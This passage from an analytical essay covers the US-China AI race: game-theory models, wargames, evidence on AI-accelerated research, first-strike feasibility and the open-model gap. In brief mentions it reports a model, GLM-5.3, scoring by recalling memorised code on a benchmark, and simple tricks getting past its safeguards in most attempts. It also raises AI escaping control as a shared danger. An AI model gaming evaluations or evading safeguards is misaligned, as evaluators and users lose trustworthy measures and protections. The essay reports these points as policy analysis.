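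Better information also would not reduce the commitment problem. A state that could follow its rival's progress perfectly might learn that it had nothing to fear, or it might learn exactly when its last chance to act would be. Kreps is persuasive about wars that begin with a misunderstanding, but her remedy is much less useful when a government correctly foresees an outcome it dislikes.

### When do both sides accelerate?

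The decision to hurry should be considered separately from the decision to attack. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risks and makes any resulting AGI riskier. Neither country knows what the other will choose. Exactly one of them develops AGI, by which Abraham and colleagues mean technology that breaks sharply with existing AI. That country receives a payoff A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later.

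They find that countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of coming first outweighs the risk they see in hurrying. When the risk is larger, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

Suppose A is 10 and B is 2. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance. If either accelerates, both bear an added risk worth c.

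| What the countries do | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates alone | 7.4 for it, 2.6 for the other | 5.4 for it, 0.6 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

Coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, and accelerating always raises a country's chance of coming first by 30 percentage points, for an expected gain of 2.4. If c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better to accelerate whatever the other does, but both then end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. If c is 3, a country does better to hold back if it expects the other to hold back. If it expects the other to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because it will bear the added risk anyway.

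In this second case, each country will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 80 per cent likely to do the same, compared with about 11 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's example. Making second place more attractive would lower this threshold. If B were 6, perhaps because the winner had credibly promised to share the benefits, the threshold would be 40 per cent. But the commitment problem makes such a promise hard to believe.

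Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. Real governments will not. Suppose one government puts c at 1 and the other at 3, and each knows what the other thinks. The first accelerates regardless. The second knows this, so it accelerates too, because 3 is better than 0.6. A single government that is alarmed about losing, or relaxed about safety, can therefore start a race that the other would have avoided.

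Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In their numerical example, that holds only if both governments think the risk is high and trust each other to act on it.

The outlook is worse when a model lets states interfere with each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the competition less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or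 AI that escapes control.

Root finds that repetition makes matters worse, although it usually helps players escape a prisoner's dilemma because those who will meet again can reward cooperation and punish cheating. The model in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* allows for this kind of cooperation as long as enough time remains. A race to AGI may not meet that condition, because the winner might never have to face its rival on equal terms again. In each model, a danger that both sides share gives them a reason to hold back, while a danger that only the loser faces gives them a reason to hurry.

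### What players do in simulated crises

All these models depend on payoffs that somebody chose, so researchers have also asked people to play the part of governments. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about whether competitors in an AI race would attack each other's AI industries. The game is meant to show when players would turn to cyberattacks or military force, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The research team had only begun playing it and describes its findings as initial observations and hypotheses, so they can't yet settle whether uncertainty restrains leaders or alarms them.

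Other RAND exercises lean towards alarm. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game about two rival national AI projects, in which players who expected an advantage from being first wanted a more aggressive response. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter account, describes six sessions of another scenario, "Cyber Surprise", in which players act as the American president's senior security advisers. They learn that China has an AI system that is rapidly repairing weaknesses that American spies had been using in Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, and nobody can prove who is responsible.

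The players had little reliable information about the Chinese system or about how far comparable American models had come. Many still wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. We would expect this from the waiting example, because the players' opportunity was closing. But the United States was also already under attack in the scenario, so it cannot show how leaders would respond to uncertainty alone.

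Games may also exaggerate people's willingness to act. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that wargames bias players strongly towards action, unlike real life. Players have only a few hours and usually want to do something, while a president can let a crisis drift for months. Players' backgrounds also affect their choices in ways that are hard to measure, and most games run only a few times with many things changing at once.

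RAND's wider programme illustrates the problem of small samples. Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team ran nine AI crisis scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, an average of fewer than six runs each. He says the aim is to prepare decision-makers, not to predict what they will do. A test of whether uncertainty causes attacks would have to run one scenario many times and change only what the players knew. Suppose researchers told six groups that a rival's AGI was certain and six that it was doubtful, and six of the twelve games ended in an attack. Even if the briefing made no difference, chance alone would split those attacks four to two, or more unevenly, in over half of such experiments.

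## How large and how sudden a shift in power could AI bring?

A government has most reason to fear a rival's lead in AI if the lead would bring a lot of power quickly, because a slower shift leaves room for bargains. The danger therefore depends on how fast AI improves and how much power the improvements give to whoever has them first.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Forecasts of very fast progress usually rest on a feedback loop. AI companies improve their models by writing code, designing experiments, running them on large numbers of chips and interpreting the results. A model that can do some of this work speeds up the development of its successor, which can do more of it. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects describes how this loop works in AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025. Companies first build AI that can do all the programming in AI research. Automating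 the rest of the research would then take people perhaps five years without AI, but less with help from the new AI programmers.

The loop speeds up only if each advance speeds up research more than it makes the next advance harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes a year, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling also takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven. If this pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit into four years, so something other than rising difficulty, such as a shortage of chips, would have to end the process. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing the research.

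Steps that AI cannot speed up also limit how fast the loop runs. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, an assistant that did everything else instantly would only double their pace.

### The evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence on the loop comes from a single company. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, eleven weeks of access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing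 power did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

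In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, far more than METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, but both figures could be right. If AI makes part of the work twelve times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means that it helps with about 45 per cent of the work. Making AI infinitely fast at those tasks would raise the speed-up only to 1.8. Any large further gain would have to come from AI taking over other tasks, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

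Outsiders learned late that Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought Anthropic's public report in August understated the speedup. A foreign government that relied on what the company published would therefore have underestimated it.

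### Forecasts that moved by years

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts sharply forward in response to METR's findings. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

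They start from the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, which they put at 1.7 times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. They then extrapolate in several ways:

| Method | When it predicts a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
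| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. The last method also gives a later date when the group assumes that the speed-up in May was only 1.2.

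The group's record is also a reason for caution. Its April 2025 scenario had AI automating its own development in 2027. By the end of 2025 the group had moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. It then shortened its forecasts in April 2026, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains, and in November it returned to 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent.

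Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and this group publishes its reasoning and errors. But a government that relied on these forecasts for its view of AI would have relaxed at the end of 2025 and become alarmed eleven months later. The chance of a sudden shift in power (q in the earlier model) can therefore change much faster than armies or treaties can.

### What AI can do at work

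Most of METR's evidence comes from benchmarks, and models do worse on ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65 per cent for the two leading models. The paper also points out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks.

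In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to recognize which findings mattered. These weaknesses are serious because choosing good experiments is one of the tasks AI would have to take over for the loop to accelerate much further.

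AI's scores on some kinds of real work are nevertheless rising quickly. In the Remote Labor Index, AI attempts 240 jobs that freelancers had been paid to do, and professionals judge whether its results are as good as the freelancer's. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that the best model succeeded at 2.5 per cent of them in October 2025, 15.8 per cent in July 2026 and 41.3 per cent in November. The index leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and projects that last for months.

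OpenAI's figures on its own research can support either side. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its AI agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the software that serves finished models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can reliably handle in real work are much shorter than the best-known forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

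Naam is right that these agents are still a long way from replacing researchers. But a success rate that doubles in seven months doesn't suggest stagnation, and the argument uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. METR could settle much of this by repeating its study at OpenAI and Google and publishing more of the evidence. The forecasts will also be tested soon. If AI does a growing share of the research but models improve no faster, experiments or chips are probably limiting the feedback loop.

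### From better models to stronger states

Some of the dispute about pace concerns how quickly people will put AI to use more than what AI can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform economies over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the time people and organizations take to change how they work. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganize production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

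They also doubt that greater intelligence brings unlimited power. They expect AI to do little better than trained people at predicting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests, because luck and other people's resistance limit what anyone can achieve.

The two camps disagree less than their forecasts suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree about how soon that could happen and whether a company could build such a system before the rest of society had time to adjust.

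Hong and colleagues note that AI surpasses people on more and more benchmarks, while its economic impact seems so far to be growing more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this gap, but it does not contradict METR, since research at one company could double in speed long before other industries changed much.

Armies also face delays. If the American military is five or ten years behind the laboratories, as Scharre estimates, even a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 might not change the balance of forces until the 2030s. But the delay depends on how a state would use AI. It would need factories, trained soldiers and new tactics to fight with swarms of drones, but it might need only a model, some computing time and a small team to break into a rival's networks. Slow adoption is therefore much less reassuring about cyberattacks than about conventional war. Productivity statistics would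 help to settle the argument about economies, but the most useful measure for armies is the time between designing an AI-enabled weapon and having units that can use it.

### The claim that months could be decisive

If the feedback loop becomes very strong, even a short lead could matter. A six-month lead equals one year of past progress if research runs at twice the historical pace, and five years if it runs at ten times that pace. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because it might separate AI about as capable as people from AI that is far more capable. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. They therefore want states to deter one another from seeking such a monopoly.

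Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters propose several routes from better AI to a decisive strategic advantage:

- **Disabling nuclear forces.** AI might find a rival's hidden submarines and missile launchers, or break into the systems that control them, so that an attacker could destroy the whole force at once.
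- **Missile defence.** Better sensors and targeting might let a state shoot down whatever its rival launched in return.
- **Dominance in cyberspace.** Superhuman hackers might shut down a rival's armed forces, industry or government.
- **Explosive growth.** AI and robots might expand a state's industry so fast that it could outproduce everyone else. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every missile a rival has.

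On this view, once AI can do its own research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow. That holds while progress keeps accelerating, but if the leader ran into a limit, a follower six months behind on the same path would close most of the gap, and it might copy the leader's work in the meantime. This view also assumes that the leader can control the AI it builds. Many who expect equally fast progress doubt this, and they think winning the race would probably lead to disaster for everyone, including the winner.

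### Why a disarming strike is so difficult

In the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI will not free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear weapons changed war by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape this danger, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon uses "AGI" to cover everything from current models to superintelligence, so he means the argument to hold however capable AI becomes.

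A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. If the rival has 300 separate weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, three will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is below 5 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is about one in four.

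The attacker also has no good way to estimate these chances. The strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. AI could run simulations, but these would rest on assumptions about how the enemy hid its forces and how its officers would behave. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could produce a trustworthy estimate from such poor information. He draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from all the necessary sensors may be impossible for any computer.

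Missile defence could make up for some of these failures. If the attacker destroys 99 per cent of the weapons and intercepts 90 per cent of the rest, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 74 per cent. Fearon says little about this combination, which is more worrying than a first strike or defence alone. The attacker would still have to accept a one-in-four risk of losing at least one city, while relying on two systems that nobody had tested against the real enemy.

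The target also has many ways to make the problem harder, and some of them are cheap:

- It can add decoys, which multiply the number of things an attacker must find and hit.
- It can choose routes and hiding places at random. An AI cannot predict a coin toss that a general makes in a closed room.
- It can disconnect its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and use printed tables of random codes for messages it has to send by radio.
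- It can get around missile defences. Missiles that change course in flight are harder to intercept, and Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo. A desperate state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country in advance.

Fearon concedes that AI would defeat all this if it could control people's minds, but he thinks that would cause much larger problems than the nuclear balance. He compares some debates about AGI to a game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, no defence is worth discussing, and no state could safely trust even its own government with it.

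Cheap measures can still be dangerous. Missiles that need no further orders after launch are harder to hack but cannot be called back. A smuggled bomb could fall into the wrong hands, and its discovery could start the war the bomb was meant to prevent. Fearon accepts that states might go through a costly and risky arms race to restore their ability to retaliate.

### What nuclear weapons do not protect

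Wealth alone may not be enough for a state to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Before nuclear weapons, a much richer country could usually build a larger army and conquer a poorer one. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and it has not given them up despite American superiority. He compares past wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side would expect to win, and confrontations between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win such an auction even if it is weaker.

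This is a good argument against the fear of conquest, but states can lose a great deal without being invaded. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when its economy fell behind, and it still lost its allies and then broke apart. A country far ahead in AI might draw away its rival's trading partners, set the terms on which others could use the technology, and win disputes that nobody would risk a nuclear war over. In the earlier model, nuclear weapons limit how much a state can lose but don't eliminate the loss. They also make the loss more likely to come gradually, through trade and diplomacy, which leaves more time for bargains.

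Fearon is less sure about conventional war. AI could greatly improve the speed and accuracy of targeting, which might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American forces could respond by dispersing and hiding, but only if they had time. He cites Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh in a war with Armenian forces. Such gains matter, but he sees none as novel as the change nuclear weapons brought. He guesses that AI will favour the defence once both sides have it, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground.

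Fearon is also unsure about the effect of cyberattacks. If both sides can break into each other's systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, which might discourage both from starting one. But if one side could find and remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's communications and sensors, its conventional forces would have a large advantage, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. He wrote in 2025, before the large advances in AI hacking of 2026, which make the question more pressing. It would help to know how long intruders can stay in a well-defended military network once the defenders also have the best AI, and how quickly a force can operate again after losing its communications. Fearon expects a cyberattack on nuclear forces to do only temporary damage, so the attacker would have to follow it by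 bombing the rival or overthrowing its government.

### When the target believes the strike would work

Mueller's argument about beliefs implies that a government may act on a danger that Fearon thinks is imaginary. No one can test a disarming strike, and the uncertainty about whether it would work restrains the attacker but does little to reassure the target.

Fearon has a partial answer. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. But a frightened state can move its launchers, send more submarines to sea or add decoys, all of which are far safer than attacking a nuclear power. Fear of a first strike leads to a preventive attack only if the government thinks such measures would fail or come too late.

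The pace of AI matters even if Fearon is right about everything else. A state can disperse its mobile launchers within days, but it needs years to build submarines. A state that expects the threat to develop over a decade can repair its deterrent as the threat grows, but one that expects it within months has only the quick measures, some of which would alarm its rival. For example, it might put its missiles on higher alert, or allow local commanders to fire if they lost contact with the capital. Either step would make an accidental war more likely.

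States can learn more about whether AI could find hidden forces than about most questions concerning AGI, because they can search for their own. A navy can use its best sensors and AI to look for its own submarines, and an army can do the same for its mobile launchers. Repeated failure would support Fearon and give the government grounds to wait. If the searches succeeded, the government would learn that a rival might soon be able to do the same, and probably how long it had to respond. It would keep the results secret either way, so its rivals would still have to guess.

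## How long could one state keep an AI lead to itself?

An AI breakthrough is far less threatening to a government that expects to match it within a year. Since the spring of 2026, researchers have used several methods to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, and most of their estimates fall between two and eight months. President Trump said in September 2026 that the American lead was at least a year.

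Most of the measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. The comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

### How researchers measure the gap

The simplest method is to compare dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes the day a developer released a model's weights and counts back to the day the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as well on a broad index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. Headlines of "two months" and "three months" can therefore describe the same model.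 Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so an American company can trail a Chinese one.

The American government's figures come from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and is 50 per cent when the two are equal. CAISI estimates each model's ability from thousands of answers, then compares the release dates of a Chinese model and the American model closest to it in ability. In April 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as able as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which is a good reason to prefer its figure.

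Several groups have looked at hacking in particular. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, who warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models both short hacking problems and simulated company networks to break into, and reports the results in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

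| Who measured | What they tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, broad index | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January, broad index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, broad tests and hacking | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on networks |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
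| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, broad tests | 8 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

The gap tends to look smaller on tests that anyone can download. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show the same pattern. The model scored 90 per cent against GPT-5.5's 96 on a public set of hard science questions, but 44 against 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

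Developers may have trained on the public test questions or similar ones. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in public code. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memory inflates the scores of both open and closed models. Some public tests are also now too easy to separate the best models.

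Open models fall further behind as tasks get longer and less tidy. AISI found this with GLM-5.2, though it considers its evidence from simulated networks weaker because it has only a few such networks. When Epoch tried AI on its own staff's work, closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while open models struggled even with those. A Chinese company could therefore be three months behind on a benchmark but much further behind in building AI that can replace an analyst.

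None of these measurements covers models that companies have not released. If an American laboratory finishes a model three months before releasing it and a Chinese laboratory waits only one month, a measured gap of two months means a real gap of four. American companies hold some models back. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations in April 2026, and did not put its Fable 5 model on general sale until June.

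Trump's figure is hard to reconcile with this unless he meant something broader than models. For the best models inside laboratories to be a year apart, American companies would have to hold theirs back from release four to ten months longer than Chinese companies do. A year or more is plausible for chips, or for the industry as a whole. Other officials have given shorter estimates. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said three to six months, according to The Straits Times, and in May 2026 Emil Michael of the Pentagon said six to twelve. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes how much comfort American leaders had taken in estimates like Michael's until Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

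### How advances reach rivals

A rival can learn a lot from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned through problems step by step, but kept most of its training method secret. DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same, the following January, 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. DeepSeek then published its method, which spread the idea further. Interconnects attributes R1 to a laboratory that changed direction faster than many American companies did, but Kimi K3 to a company that was good at scaling up known methods, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. If that is right about K3, keeping any single discovery secret would not have delayed it much.

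Engineers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including unpublished details such as which experiments failed. Liang Mong-song, for example, was a senior engineer at the chipmaker TSMC before he went to Samsung. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which was making far more advanced chips within a few years. Some people take documents too. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms.

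Releasing a model's weights makes the finished model available to everyone at once. In 2026 this mostly meant Chinese companies giving models to the rest of the world. In June, Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, warned in the Council's interview *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* that China would soon have a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and would release it for anyone to use. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, on a test of attacks on the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100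 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but CAISI and Epoch also rank GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model at hacking.

Nobody can recall weights once they are public, but companies can stop publishing new ones. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports that Meta has moved from its open Llama models to closed ones, that Moonshot attached stricter conditions to K3 than to K2, and that Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest model. If Chinese companies also closed their models, third countries would fall much further behind, while the gap between China and the United States might not change.

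A company can distill a rival's model without help from the rival's staff. It sends the model a large number of questions, often through many accounts, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The rival model's answers serve as examples of good work, so training on them saves a great deal of trial and error. But the company can learn only what it thinks to ask about and what the rival allows its model to answer, and it has to wait until the model is on sale.

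A thief who steals the weights gets the whole model and does not have to wait. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, which an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second could send in three and a half hours. If a company let only ten megabits a second leave the machines holding its weights, the same theft would take two weeks, and its security staff would have a fair chance of noticing. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 distinct attack methods, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, so this limit would be only one of many precautions.

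### The accusations of distillation

The American government made its September accusation against six Chinese companies shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. American officials had made a similar accusation in April, shortly before Trump visited Beijing. Between the two, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology to make Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. China denies the allegations.

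The most specific public evidence comes from Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Those numbers are too large for casual testing, but only Anthropic has the records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Even if the accusation is true, the legal position is unclear. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, so American developers complain about breaches of their terms of service instead.

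The Decoder also cites Kimi K3's weakness at hacking as support for the charge. CAISI scored K3 at 32 per cent on a test of building exploits, on which Mythos Preview had scored 57 per cent. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a company copying their models would collect few examples to learn from. But a company that had put less effort into hacking would have the same weakness, and Z.ai nearly matched Mythos Preview on attacks against Chrome within weeks.

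A better test would compare how fast Chinese companies catch up on skills that American companies sell and on skills that they block. If Chinese companies catch up mainly by copying, the gap should be much longer for the blocked skills. The results so far conflict. Epoch finds a gap of four months in general and six to seven in hacking, as the copying theory predicts, while CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind in general and only four in hacking.

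Copying also cannot easily explain why a follower moves ahead. Soon after its release, Kimi K3 beat the leading models from both Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios. Most likely, some Chinese companies did distil American models and saved time and money by doing so, but would be competitive without it. Nobody knows how many months it saved them.

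### What a copied model does not bring

A state that copies a model still needs chips to run it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips as the set-up for serving Kimi K3, and describes the model as open but beyond the means of most who download it. The best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points lower on the index Mozilla used. If a state stole the weights of a rival's model but had only a tenth as many chips to run it, the rival could still run ten times as many AI programmers, analysts or hackers at once.

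Stolen model weights don't include the data, software and failed experiments that went into making them. A thief can run and adjust the model, but needs skilled engineers to build the next one. Companies with many customers may also have an advantage in user feedback, which others can't download. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on this feedback.

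Finally, an organization has to put the model to use. Among large companies, 73 per cent have adopted closed AI and 57 per cent open models, although Mozilla finds that the two kinds perform nearly equally in coding and general knowledge. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* explains that a company running its own model has to secure, update and supervise it. Armies would have to do the same, with higher stakes and usually with older computers.

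### Inventors and adopters

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that when a technology is useful in almost every industry, the country that invents it often gains less than the country that uses it most widely. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, in large part because it spread machine tools and standardized parts through its factories and trained enough ordinary engineers to use them. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans feared it would overtake them. The United States stayed ahead because far more of its industries learned to use computers.

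The Royal Navy built the first aircraft carriers, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were using carriers better. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz explains such cases by how much an innovation costs and how far an armed force has to change to use it. An innovation spreads quickly when both are low, but when both are high, few states adopt it and those that do keep their advantage for longer. Copying an AI model can be cheap, while rebuilding an army around it is slow and unpopular with officers whose careers depend on the old way of fighting. A state that adopted AI well might therefore keep its advantage for years, even if its laboratories led by only a few months.

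Mallaby applies this reasoning to the present and doubts that the first country to build the best model will win. He toured Chinese AI companies in March 2026 and found them focused on applications, such as cameras and robots that service high-speed trains in place of mechanics. This anecdote from a guided visit doesn't show that China uses AI more widely than the United States does.

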